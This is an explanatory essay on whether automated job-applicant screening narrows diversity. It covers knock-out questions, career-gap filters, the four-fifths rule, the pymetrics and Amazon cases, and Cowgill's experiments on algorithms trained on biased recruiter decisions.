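# Do automated screening and ranking systems reduce the diversity of the people they admit?

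## How applicants are screened, and three meanings of diversity

Automated screening is the use of software to filter, score or rank job applicants before a person looks at them. It grew with online applications. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study of hiring by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, reports an average of almost 120 applicants per job posting in the early 2010s and 250 per corporate posting by the end of the decade. Companies typically interviewed four to six of the 250, and software is a cheap way to narrow the pool that far.

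Human resources managers expected the software to save money and bring in a more diverse set of applicants. Fuller and colleagues concluded that the pursuit of efficiency had instead narrowed the pool until it excluded qualified people. Both views can be partly right, because "diversity" has several meanings and "the software" includes several tools.

### From advert to offer

An applicant for a claims clerk job at a large insurer might have the right experience and have taken eight months off work to care for a parent.

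The narrowing starts before this person applies. A recruiter opens the vacancy in the applicant-tracking system, the software an employer uses to receive, store, search and sort applications. The recruiter usually starts from the last advert for the same job. Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. For jobs below graduate level, 72% reused the old posting or changed it only slightly, so requirements pile up over the years. Job platforms then distribute the advert, and their algorithms affect who sees it.

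The clerk fills in a web form and uploads a CV. The applicant-tracking system stores both and extracts job titles, dates and qualifications into searchable fields. A knock-out question, such as "Do you have the right to work in this country?", automatically removes an application if the answer is wrong. Other filters use the extracted fields and may reject the clerk. Among employers that filtered or ranked by software, 48% filtered out applicants below graduate level who had a gap of more than six months in their work history.

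An application that has not been rejected by this point may go to a screening model, a statistical or language model that scores applicants or recommends which ones to advance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in detail, using records from one vendor, pymetrics, for December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each new applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. If an applicant had played for another employer within the past 330 days, pymetrics reused the stored results.

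At pymetrics, the score comes from the assessment. Elsewhere it may come from the CV, with a test or a recorded video interview to follow. Either way, the recruiter gets a list. Some pymetrics clients saw applicants sorted into two categories, others into red, yellow and green, and others into five tiers. The recruiter picks people to call, and a manager interviews them and makes the offer. Software does little in these last steps beyond scheduling interviews and running background checks.

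A knock-out question rejects applicants without anyone having to open their files. A score only ranks them, so a recruiter can still open the file at the bottom of the list. In a small pool a low score is a handicap, but with thousands of applicants it is close to a rejection. The pymetrics positions drew 2,404 applications each on average, and 41.8% of applications were labeled "do not recommend", or about a thousand per position. Bommasani and colleagues treat that label as a rejection because nobody could go through so many applications by hand. This is a reasonable assumption, but their data can't confirm it because they contain recommendations, not the employers' decisions. Earlier research that they cite, on smaller pools, found that recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18 to 31% of the time.

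### Three things that can narrow

One kind of diversity that can narrow during screening is the mix of groups among those who pass, meaning the shares of women, Black applicants, people over 40 and so on.

Diversity can also mean the range of backgrounds. An atypical candidate, such as the clerk with the eight-month break, is someone whose career, schooling or way of presenting themselves differs from that of most people hired before, whether or not the candidate belongs to a legally protected group.

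Diversity can also mean variety in the decisions that different employers make about the same person. A person rejected by one firm may get a fresh judgement at the next, or the same answer everywhere. In the extreme case, called systemic rejection, every employer that assesses a person rejects them.

Selection can easily be diverse in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose two employers each receive the same 100 applicants, 50 women and 50 men, and each passes 25 women and 25 men. If the employers share one tool, the same 50 people pass at both and the other 50 fail at both. If they judge independently, only about 25 people fail at both. Neither employer could spot the difference from its own figures. A firm can also hire equal numbers of men and women but take all of them from the same four universities.

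The pymetrics records are a real case of the same thing. The games make no use of a CV, so a missing degree or a career break cannot count directly against a player. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, says in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that people often struggle because of what is on their CV or missing from it, and that a process without CVs would in principle remove that barrier. Yet 42 of the models served more than one company, so a refusal at one company meant a refusal at the others. Of the applicants who tried ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, which is more than chance would produce. The design therefore removes one barrier for people with unusual careers but also makes some refusals repeat. It is unclear how much those people benefit, because Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether atypical candidates fared better, and training on current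 employees could bring the old preferences back through the games.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The standard calculation for the mix of groups comes from US employment law. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given step. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 100 of 200 applicants from group A pass, and 35 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the impact ratio for group B is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny.

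A ratio does not account for chance, so analysts add a significance test. They assume that both groups are equally likely to pass, here with a probability of 45%, since 135 of the 300 applicants passed. They then estimate how much the pass rates of two groups of these sizes would typically differ by chance, and divide the actual gap by that figure. A result of 1.96 or more means that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The result in the example is about 2.5, so the gap is statistically significant as well as large. US regulators call that combination adverse impact.

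With a fifth as many applicants, 20 of 40 passing against 7 of 20, the ratio is still 0.70, but the test gives 1.1, so the difference could be due to chance. In a very large pool, a difference can be too big to attribute to chance and still pass the four-fifths rule. If 10,000 people apply from each group, and 50% of one and 45% of the other pass, the test gives about 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but the ratio is 0.90 and the rule does not flag it.

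The result also depends on whether applications are pooled or counted job by job. Across all pymetrics applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, comfortably above the four-fifths threshold, but US guidelines look at each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 17.6%. Correcting for multiple tests lowered the share to 10.6%. A model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs can look balanced on average. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and only 16% gave the United States as their country, so these figures show how the tool performs by an American standard more than they describe the American labour market.

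Selection rates are also calculated only from people who applied, so they leave out anyone who never saw the advert or was put off by a long list of requirements.

### The choice of comparison

An impact ratio of 0.70 describes one tool at one step. Whether the tool has reduced diversity depends on what would have happened without it. If the recruiters it replaced would have passed 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.60, the tool is an improvement, though it still falls short of equal pass rates. If another available model would reach 0.85 and pick equally good workers, the employer is accepting a loss of diversity that it could avoid. A vendor and a critic can disagree about the same ratio because they are comparing it with different benchmarks.

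Human screening is harder to measure than automated screening, because recruiters seldom record a score and real applicants differ in many ways at once. Researchers usually address this with a paired test, also called a correspondence study. They invent applications that match in everything that should matter, vary one signal, such as the name, at random, send the applications to real employers and count the replies. Because the researchers control the applications, a consistent gap in replies can only come from the signal.

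Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) made the method famous by answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. In their study, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), about 6.5% of applicants with distinctively Black names got a callback. The rate for applicants with distinctively white names was 50% higher, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the largest experiment of this kind in the United States. Starting in late 2019, with a break in the first months of the pandemic, the researchers sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest companies. They aimed for 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and four pairs of applications per vacancy, with one distinctively white and one distinctively Black name in every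 pair. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The main estimate of the gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

Not all later papers report this number. Gao and colleagues give it as 1.6 points and describe that as the gap after adjustment for employer and occupation. The main estimate in the original paper is 2.1 points, and 1.6 is one of its three estimates of how much the gap varies between companies. The difference affects comparisons between machines and the human benchmark. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 2.12 points in a language model from 2023 and wrote that it exceeded the field result, but it matches the original 2.1.

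The average hides a great deal. The gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the gap itself. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues could name 23 companies as discriminating against Black names while keeping the expected share of false accusations at or below 5%. For sex the pattern was stranger. Men and women did equally well on average, but the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points, because some favoured men and others favoured women. A woman who met a cold reception at one firm could do better at another. That kind of escape depends on employers differing, which is why the variety of decisions deserves a place beside the mix of groups. (Bommasani and colleagues reuse these same data as a picture of employers who decide independently.)

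The experiment is a limited human baseline because the applications went through company web portals, so the results include the effects of any filters the companies used. Kline and colleagues found that the gap varied little across the vendors that power those portals, and inferred that screening algorithms probably do not explain why companies differ. But that comparison would not reveal an effect common to all the vendors. Where a company required a personality test, the researchers arranged for every applicant to pass, so the experiment does not measure the effect of that test. The invented applicants also had ordinary local work histories, so the results cover differences by name, sex and age, but not how atypical candidates fare.

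A paired test detects unequal treatment of equal applications, which an impact ratio can miss. In the Kline data, the ratio of contact rates is about 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet the whole gap is due to the name. A paired test cannot detect a rule that treats everyone alike but selects a smaller share of one group because real applicants differ. The pymetrics models never received a name, so they would show no gap in a test that varied only names, but their impact ratios fell below 0.8 at many positions.

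### How common automated screening is

Many accounts of automated screening begin by claiming that over 90% of employers screen applicants with software. Bommasani and colleagues make this claim about US employers, and Smith attributes it to the World Economic Forum, which had publicised *Hidden Workers* in 2021. The figure comes from that study, where it has a narrower meaning.

Fuller and colleagues surveyed employers about recruitment management systems, software that works alongside an applicant-tracking system to advertise jobs and score candidates. They found that 63% of employers had one, and reported that more than 90% of employers used theirs to filter or rank applicants (94% for jobs below graduate level and 92% for higher-skilled jobs). Since only 63% had a system, these percentages must be shares of that group, which makes the 94% about 59% of all employers surveyed. In the United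 States, where 75% had a system, it would be about 70% if the same share applied. The survey excluded firms with fewer than 50 staff. "Filter or rank" also includes simply sorting applicants by years of experience, so the figures don't measure the use of artificial intelligence.

The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are 'hiding' candidates from recruiters* (2021) misreports another figure from the same study, stating that automated systems stop an estimated 27 million people from finding full-time work. Fuller and colleagues estimated that the United States had 27.4 million "hidden workers", but 63% of these were part-timers who could work more hours, a third were not looking for work, and the study listed software as one of several barriers.

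Official surveys of whether businesses use artificial intelligence give much lower figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20% of businesses used AI in at least one function between December 2025 and May 2026, and 37% of firms with at least 250 employees did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a supplement to the same survey, which about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Firms that used AI used it most for sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Human resources was one of the 15 functions listed but was not in the top three, so at most 41% of these firms used AI for it. If about 18% of all US firms use AI, no more than about 7% can have been using it in human resources, and screening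 is only part of that.

A simple count of firms understates job seekers' exposure to AI, because large firms do much of the hiring. The 18% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* rises to 32% when weighted by employment. Federal Reserve (2026) compares the Census figure of 18% with 78% from the Atlanta Fed's survey of businesses, which also weights by employment. In the European Union, 20% of enterprises used AI for any purpose in 2025, from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to the Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

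At the high end, *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, a company that sells help with CVs. Many small firms have no hiring managers, so the 73% cannot stand for employers in general. Surveys of AI use, however, undercount automated screening, because a firm whose applicant-tracking system rejects everyone with a six-month gap in employment can truthfully answer that it uses no AI.

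## Keyword filters, knock-out questions and rules about career gaps

Unlike models trained on past hires or language models that read CVs, a rule about employment gaps involves no learning. The employer sets a condition, and the software checks each application against it and either passes it on or stops it. Because the rule is fixed, anyone can work out in advance whom it will exclude. It is much harder to find out how many employers let such rules reject people and how many able applicants they lose that way.

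### How the rules work and whom they miss

Parsing is the extraction of a CV's contents into fields, and a mistake here carries through to every later rule. CIO's *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems* describes a test in which the research firm Bersin & Associates wrote an ideal CV for a clinical scientist job and submitted it to a system from Taleo, then arguably the leading vendor. The system lost one of the candidate's jobs because the CV gave the date before the employer's name, and it missed several degrees. The ideal candidate scored 43% for relevance. The test is more than a decade old, but parsing still causes trouble. Resume Genius, which sells CV-writing software, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers for its *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026), and 21% said that formatting or parsing problems made CVs harder to review.

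Keyword filters then search the text for words from the job description. MPR News' *Turned down for a job?* (2013) describes an applicant named Woodfield, who later learned from a company representative that its system had disqualified him because his CV lacked the phrase "HR Services". Fuller and colleagues point out that filters can also exclude veterans who have the skills for a hard-to-fill job but lack the required civilian credential.

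Degree and experience minimums stand in for skills that are harder to check. In *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, a set of interviews by Enhancv, another CV-writing company, Kristin Palumbo described how this works at the educational publisher she recruits for. If a job requires a bachelor's degree, the form asks whether the applicant has one, and a "no" removes the application automatically. This excludes people without a degree who learned the work by doing it. Rules about years of experience or previous job titles can also exclude career changers. In the Resume Genius survey, 79% of managers agreed that self-taught skills or a strong portfolio are as valuable as formal education, and only 2% ruled out career changers altogether. But managers can't act on those views if the form has already removed the applicant.

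Knock-out questions mostly concern eligibility, but their wording matters. Vickie Marandina, a human resources executive at a company in the senior living business, told Enhancv that one question removes probably 30% of applicants for her more technical roles. As she phrased it, the question asks in one sentence whether the applicant is a US resident and whether they need visa sponsorship. If the form reads that way, an immigrant with a permanent right to work has to answer yes to one half and no to the other. A yes-or-no question about criminal records leaves no room for the offence or how long ago it happened, and many employers will not consider anyone who has been in prison.

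A gap rule uses only dates, so it treats the claims clerk like anyone else with an eight-month gap. Fuller and colleagues list other people it removes: women who had a difficult pregnancy, people with a sick spouse, and military spouses who moved because of a new posting.

Match scores combine several of these checks into a percentage based largely on wording. Recruiters described two settings to Enhancv, one that rejects any CV matching the advert by less than 75% and one that rejects anyone who shows fewer than seven of ten required skills. Jon Ciampi, whose company Preptel sold advice on getting past these systems, told CIO that they give most weight to phrases that are rare across the employer's adverts. If that is right, applicants from other industries lose the most points on the terms they are least likely to use.

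Recruiters also apply rules like these when they search databases for people who have not applied. Pin (2026), a vendor of recruiting software, reports that 70.7% of more than 37,000 searches on its platform between January 2024 and May 2026 were limited to people who had worked at particular named employers, and 45.7% set a minimum number of years of experience. Some recruiters also required a minimum time in the current job, and 96% of those set it at exactly 12 months, the platform's default. In a sample of Pin's profiles, 14.0% of people, and 32.7% of those at entry level, had been in their current job for less than 12 months. The default would exclude these people, though nobody seems to have decided that they were unsuitable. Pin uses these figures to sell its own matching tool, and they describe searches, not applications, but defaults could plausibly have the same effect in any system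 that has them.

### How filters compound

In WorkingNation's *AI powered hiring systems screen out qualified talent creating hidden workers*, Fuller said that filters together drop people who are 80 or 90% of the way to being qualified. For example, an able person with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten unrelated requirements has about a 35% chance of meeting all ten (0.9^10).

The same multiplication can turn small differences between groups into large ones. Suppose an employer has five requirements, and among people who could do the job, 80% of group A and 70% of group B meet each one. Every filter has an impact ratio of 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 and passes the four-fifths rule. If the requirements are independent, so that meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting another, 33% of group A (0.8 to the fifth power) and 17% of group B pass all five. The five filters together have an impact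 ratio of 0.51, which an employer would miss by checking each filter separately.

Real requirements are rarely independent. A parent who has been out of work for a year may fail a gap rule, a recent-experience rule and a keyword search for new software, all for the same reason. When failures overlap, fewer people fail in total. In the table, the pass rate for each single filter stays at 80% and 70%, and only the overlap changes.

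| How failures overlap | Group A passes all five | Group B passes all five | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all: five independent chances for everyone | 33% | 17% | 0.51 for B |
| For half of each group, one cause decides all five results | 56% | 43% | 0.77 for B |
| Completely: the same people fail every filter | 80% | 70% | 0.875 for B |
| Not at all in group A, completely in group B | 33% | 70% | 0.47 for A |

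In the second case the chain's ratio is still below four-fifths. It gets back to 0.8 only when one cause decides everything for about 61% of people. The last row is an extreme case, but it shows that the ratios of the individual filters don't determine which group has the lower overall pass rate, so an employer has to count who is left in each group after the last filter.

The gap between the groups can be wider when filters exclude different people than when they are independent. If two of the filters are independent, 64% of group A and 49% of group B pass both, a ratio of 0.77. If nobody fails both, 60% of group A and 40% of group B pass, a ratio of 0.67. That can happen when requirements exclude opposite kinds of people, such as a long minimum of experience, which removes newcomers, and a recently introduced skill, which removes experienced workers. Fuller and colleagues describe how this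 happens when employers add new requirements to an old advert and lose people with years of practice who lack the latest one.

Overlap also affects how many more people pass when an employer drops a rule. If five filters are independent, dropping one raises group B's pass rate from 17% to 24%. If they overlap completely, dropping one admits nobody new, because the other four still exclude the same people. An employer that dropped its gap rule and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the rule had never hurt anyone.

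The figures in this example do not come from real applicants. To replace them, a researcher would need each applicant's result on every filter, including those after the one that rejected them, and there is no reason for an applicant-tracking system to keep those results.

### What employers said in 2020, and since

The best-known evidence that filters remove able people is *Hidden Workers*. Fuller and colleagues surveyed about 760 executives in each country and, in May and June 2020, more than 8,000 people who were out of work, had stopped looking, or had part-time jobs and could work more.

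Among employers with recruitment management systems, 94% said that, for jobs below graduate level, their process filtered out people who could do the job but did not fit the criteria exactly. For higher-skilled jobs, 88% said so. Both percentages combine the answers "sometimes", "often" and "always", so an employer that thought this happened occasionally counts the same as one that thought it happened constantly. For the lower-skilled jobs, 78% estimated that the filters eliminated at least half of candidates, but this includes unqualified applicants, whom a filter is supposed to remove.

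Of the employers that filtered or ranked with software, 48% weeded out CVs with long gaps, which comes to about 28% of all the employers surveyed. Fuller and colleagues describe the 48% as almost half the companies surveyed.

Of the executives, 47% said that half or fewer of the people they hired below graduate level from 2017 to 2020 had met every requirement in the advert. Among employers of higher-skilled staff, only 21% said that all their hires had. So employers were regularly hiring people whom a strict filter on their own adverts would have removed. Either they did not enforce every requirement, or some of these hires came in by another route, such as a referral.

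Over five years, the workers had applied for an average of 25 jobs each and received about five invitations to a further round and 1.7 full-time offers. The long-term unemployed had applied for 44.2 jobs and received 1.2 offers. These success rates are low, but the survey had no comparison group of ordinary applicants, and workers who hear nothing can't know whether the reason was a filter, a recruiter or a stronger candidate. The study is good evidence that employers knew their filters were too strict, but it doesn't measure how many people the filters rejected.

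Later surveys of similar practices have weaker samples. In the Resume Genius survey published in early 2026, 37% of hiring managers let their applicant-tracking system screen out applications on criteria they set, and 49% reviewed CVs personally and used the system to rank or organise them. Workplace Journal's *A third of managers rely on applicant tracking systems* (2026) presents these as shares of all hiring managers. But they add up to 86%, and only 71% said their company had such a system. Unless many people ticked both answers, the percentages must be shares of the managers with a system, and the 37% is about 26% of the whole sample.

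Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) polled 1,500 US hiring managers in June, and 43% considered a long or unexplained career gap a red flag. When asked how they treat an unexplained gap, 63% said it raises questions and warrants an explanation, and 12% said they treat it as a significant negative. An automatic gap rule removes applicants before a manager can ask for that explanation. The report does not include the share of companies that still have such a rule, so it does not directly update the 2020 figure.

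### Does software reject most CVs before anyone reads them?

In a 2026 survey of 1,001 job seekers by the job site Monster, reported by HR Dive, 77% worried that a filter would remove their CV before a person saw it. The figure usually given for the share of CVs removed this way is 75%, and its origin can be traced.

The earliest source for the 75% figure is Preptel, Ciampi's company, which CIO cited for the claim that applicant-tracking systems end 75% of candidates' chances of an interview as soon as they apply. In a March 2012 press release carried in RecruitingDaily's *How to Beat the Automated Resume Screening System and Get Hired* (2012), Ciampi instead said that an average applicant had a 4 to 5% chance of a "hit" from a computer selection process. Later sources still used the 75% figure. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) called it a rejection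 rate and said it "probably" came from a Preptel study. *Defeating Robots* (Hrala, 2019) described it as the share of CVs that no human ever sees.

Christine Assaf, a human resources specialist, traced the citations for the number to Preptel, which went out of business in August 2013 (Assaf, 2020, *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer*). She found no study behind the number and no other research that measured a rejection rate. She concluded that software ranks applications and people reject them.

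That conclusion goes somewhat further than her evidence, because the lack of a study discredits the 75% but does not show that automatic rejection is rare. The most direct evidence on that point is Enhancv's interviews with 25 US recruiters in September and October 2025. Two of the 25 (8%) said their system automatically rejected CVs on content, such as a low match score. The count may really be three, because Enhancv's article says those two used Bullhorn and BambooHR but also describes a recruiter on Phenom who rejects CVs below a score threshold. The 25 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, two out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Knock-out questions were common, though the article gives their use as 84% in one place and 100% in another.

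The 8% from Enhancv's interviews conflicts less with the larger survey's 37% than it seems to. Enhancv doesn't count the automatic removal of people without a work permit, but a manager whose system does this can truthfully say that it screens out applications on set criteria. Automatic rejection seems to be routine for ineligible applicants but a minority practice for the content of a CV.

College Recruiter (2026), a job board, objects that the distinction makes no difference to an applicant who ranks too low for anyone to look. Recruiters' accounts to Enhancv partly support this. One recruiter, in consumer goods, sometimes gets more than a thousand CVs, starts with perhaps the first 300 and may begin interviewing before looking at the rest. If the search ends there, about 70% of the CVs go unread, which is close to the mythical 75%, though the software has rejected no one. But in that case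 the order of arrival decides whose CV gets read. Just over half of the recruiters (52%) said that applying early helps, because they go through applications in the order they come in. This disadvantages people who can't check adverts every day, and changing the filters for keywords or career gaps would not help them.

### How employers treat gaps without a fixed rule

A rule against career gaps narrows the range of careers only if applicants with gaps would have done better without it. Field experiments suggest that they would often have done poorly anyway. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo, in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent invented CVs to real job postings in 100 US cities and varied how long the applicant had been unemployed. They sent 12,054 CVs for 3,040 openings, according to J-PAL's *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*. Callbacks fell significantly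 as unemployment grew longer, mostly in the first eight months. A six-month cut-off is therefore within the period when callbacks were already declining.

The penalty was larger where the local labour market was tighter. This fits the idea that employers treat a long spell of unemployment as a sign of a weaker worker, and as a clearer sign where jobs are easy to find. It also means that employers adjusted for local conditions. A fixed six-month rule would not make this adjustment, so in a slump it would remove people whose gaps reflect the local economy more than their own ability.

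The experiment does not cleanly compare people with software, because some of the employers may have used filters of their own. The applicants were also unemployed when they applied, rather than having an old gap between two jobs. But although callbacks declined with time out of work, some long-unemployed applicants still got a call, whereas a strict rule would have rejected them all.

How much the rule harms someone like the claims clerk therefore depends on how many employers use it. At the 2020 rate of about 28%, and with the rule spread evenly across employers, someone with an eight-month gap who applied to ten of them would have about three applications rejected automatically. The other seven would go forward, though recruiters might still count the gap against the applicant. If the rule is concentrated among large employers or in one occupation, an applicant who depends on those jobs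 could be rejected far more often.

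## Models trained on past hires, and candidates they know little about

A screening model can penalise a career gap even if nobody wrote a rule about gaps. Most such models are trained by supervised learning. A developer collects past applications, labels each with its outcome, and runs a program that finds the combination of features that best predicts the label. The program then scores new applicants by using this combination to predict their labels. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, looked through industry surveys for firms that used any other method and found none.

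A model's score for someone like the claims clerk therefore depends on how earlier applicants with gaps fared and on what the developer counted as success.

### What the label records

Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 past applicants, 100 of whom had a career gap. Recruiters interviewed 200 of the 900 applicants without a gap and hired 40. They interviewed two of the 100 with a gap and hired one.

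| What counts as success | Without a gap | With a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an interview | 22% | 2% |
| Getting hired, with everyone who had no interview counted as a failure | 4.4% | 1% |
| Getting hired, among people who had an interview | 20% | 50% |

A model trained to predict who gets an interview copies the recruiters' decisions. Counting people who weren't interviewed as failures has much the same effect, because it marks down 98 people whose ability nobody checked. If the model uses only people who were interviewed, the gap looks like an advantage, but the evidence comes from only two people. Developers normally limit how much a model relies on such small numbers, so this one would probably ignore the gap.

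Li and colleagues describe the first two labels as common practice and cite work by Rambachan and Roth showing that such labels tend to produce more bias against racial minorities. The pymetrics models were trained on current employees and had no information about rejected applicants.

Outcomes exist only for people who were admitted, which researchers call the selective labels problem. It also makes models hard to evaluate, because if a model picks someone the recruiters turned down, nobody knows how that person would have done.

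The recorded outcomes may be biased too. Hiring decisions and performance ratings reflect the opinions of interviewers and managers, and Li and colleagues cite research in which managers underestimated women's potential.

Removing sex and race from the data does not solve this, because other features, called proxies, can still predict them. In one audit that Li and colleagues mention, the two features a CV-screening model favoured most were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. Neither has much to do with doing a job well, but both may predict whom a firm hired if it has mostly hired people from a certain background.

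### Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known case of a model learning from proxies is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of CVs sent to the company, mostly by men. The models covered some 50,000 terms from those CVs and rated candidates from one to five stars.

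By 2015 the company had noticed that its models did not rate men and women neutrally for technical jobs. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Common programming skills counted for little, since most applicants had them, while verbs more typical of male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", raised the score. Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not rule out bias from other terms. It disbanded the team by early 2017.

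Besides being biased, the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. According to Dastin's sources, their results were almost random when Amazon shut the project down. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The American Civil Liberties Union's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* concludes from the case that a tool that looks for CVs resembling its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. That is too strong as a rule about all models trained on past hires, because whether it holds depends on how the past decisions varied. The Amazon report also doesn't cover how women fared with the company's recruiters, so it can't show whether the tool made things worse.

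### When inconsistent recruiters help a model

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, presents a mathematical model of when an algorithm trained on biased decisions reduces the bias. In the model, a recruiter chooses between two types of applicant, one of which is more likely to pass the interview. The recruiter prefers the weaker type, but the weather, a sports result or a passing mood sometimes tips the choice the other way. An engineer then trains an algorithm to predict who gets an offer, counting people without an interview as failures, and the algorithm always picks the type that got offers at the higher rate.

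Suppose the stronger type passes 60% of interviews and the weaker type 30%, and the recruiter picks the stronger type for 20 of every 100 interviews. The records then contain 12 successes for the stronger type (60% of 20) and 24 for the weaker type (30% of 80). The weaker type has more recorded successes, so the algorithm picks it every time. Successes fall from 36 per 100 interviews under the biased recruiter to 30 under the algorithm, because the recruiter sometimes picked the stronger type.

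If the recruiter picks the stronger type 40 times out of 100, the records contain 24 successes for the stronger type and 18 for the weaker one. The algorithm now picks the stronger type every time, and successes rise from 42 to 60.

The tipping point is the weaker type's pass rate divided by the sum of the two pass rates, here 30 / 90, or one in three. With pass rates of 40% and 30%, it would be 43%. Small differences in ability therefore take more inconsistency to uncover than large ones. In Cowgill's terms, this inconsistency, or noise, works like an unplanned experiment, and without it the algorithm reproduces the recruiter's bias exactly.

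The tipping point depends on the label. If the engineer had recorded who got an interview, pass rates of 60% and 30% would have been visible even with 20 interviews of the stronger type.

A model that closely matches past hiring decisions may have copied recruiters' consistent bias, although a close match is normally a sign of quality. A model's weights also don't reliably show whom it helps. It may mark down applicants without experience and still improve their chances, if recruiters marked them down more. The penalty Amazon's models gave the word "women's" therefore doesn't by itself show that they made women less likely to be chosen than recruiters did.

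The algorithm also removes the inconsistency that it learned from. Once it makes the choices, candidates of the type it rejects no longer get interviews by accident, so the next version has less data to learn from.

### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers in one location. The company's algorithm was trained on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer, and it generally didn't use names or demographic data. Over roughly a year, it scored about 40,000 applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, while recruiters screened the other half as usual. Interviewers and candidates did not know about the experiment.

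On their own, recruiters interviewed about half of the candidates the algorithm picked. Interviewing its picks automatically added another 30%, whom the recruiters would have rejected. The remaining 20% or so withdrew. The candidates added by automatic interviews passed 37% of the time, and were 14% more likely to pass than those picked by both the algorithm and the recruiters. They accepted 87% of the offers they received. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, judged by lines of code added and deleted, which Cowgill calls a rudimentary measure. Interviewers rated them higher on leadership and cultural fit, but not on general aptitude.

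Cowgill reports that the algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, people from less prestigious colleges and people without a referral or previous experience, and that the gains in productivity came from these candidates. Few studies of screening look at unusual careers, so this finding is important here, but the evidence for it is incomplete. In the March 2020 draft, the sections on differences between candidates and on the role of noise contain only headings, and two of the comparisons with recruiters' picks still have "X%" in place of a figure. Cowgill's CV from May 2026 (Cowgill, 2026) does not list the paper as published or under review.

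The experiment also used the algorithm only to add interviews, never to reject someone the recruiters wanted. It therefore shows that a model can find good people whom recruiters miss, but not which people the company would lose if the model replaced the recruiters.

### The effect of thin information

Even when the labels are unbiased, a model has less information about some kinds of applicant than others. The effect on their chances depends on how the score handles uncertainty.

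Suppose two groups have the same distribution of quality, a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The employer sees only a signal, which is quality plus random error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the familiar group and 1.5 in the unfamiliar one. Everyone whose signal is above 1 passes the screen.

If the score is the best estimate of quality, it has to discount noisy signals. It divides the signal by 1 plus the variance of the error, or 1.25 for the familiar group and 3.25 for the unfamiliar one. To reach the passing score of 1, a familiar applicant therefore needs a signal of 1.25 and an unfamiliar applicant needs 3.25. About 13% of the familiar group and 4% of the unfamiliar group pass, an impact ratio of 0.27, although 16% of each group has a quality above 1.

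If the score is the raw signal, the result reverses. The unfamiliar group's signals are noisier and therefore more spread out, so more of them land above the cutoff by luck. As a result, 29% of the unfamiliar group and 19% of the familiar group pass. But the unfamiliar people who pass have an average quality of 0.66, compared with 1.29 for the familiar ones. A manager who later compared the two sets of hires might conclude that the unfamiliar group was less able, even though the groups are identical and only the measurement differs.

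Ordinary supervised models behave more like the best estimate. They give little weight to features they have rarely seen, which moves an unusual applicant's score towards the average, and an average score is too low when only one applicant in twenty gets an interview. With a lenient cutoff, the same effect helps unusual applicants. If the best estimate only has to exceed −1, 87% of the familiar group and 96% of the unfamiliar group pass, because few unfamiliar applicants get a very low estimate. Having little information about applicants therefore hurts them most when many people apply for each job.

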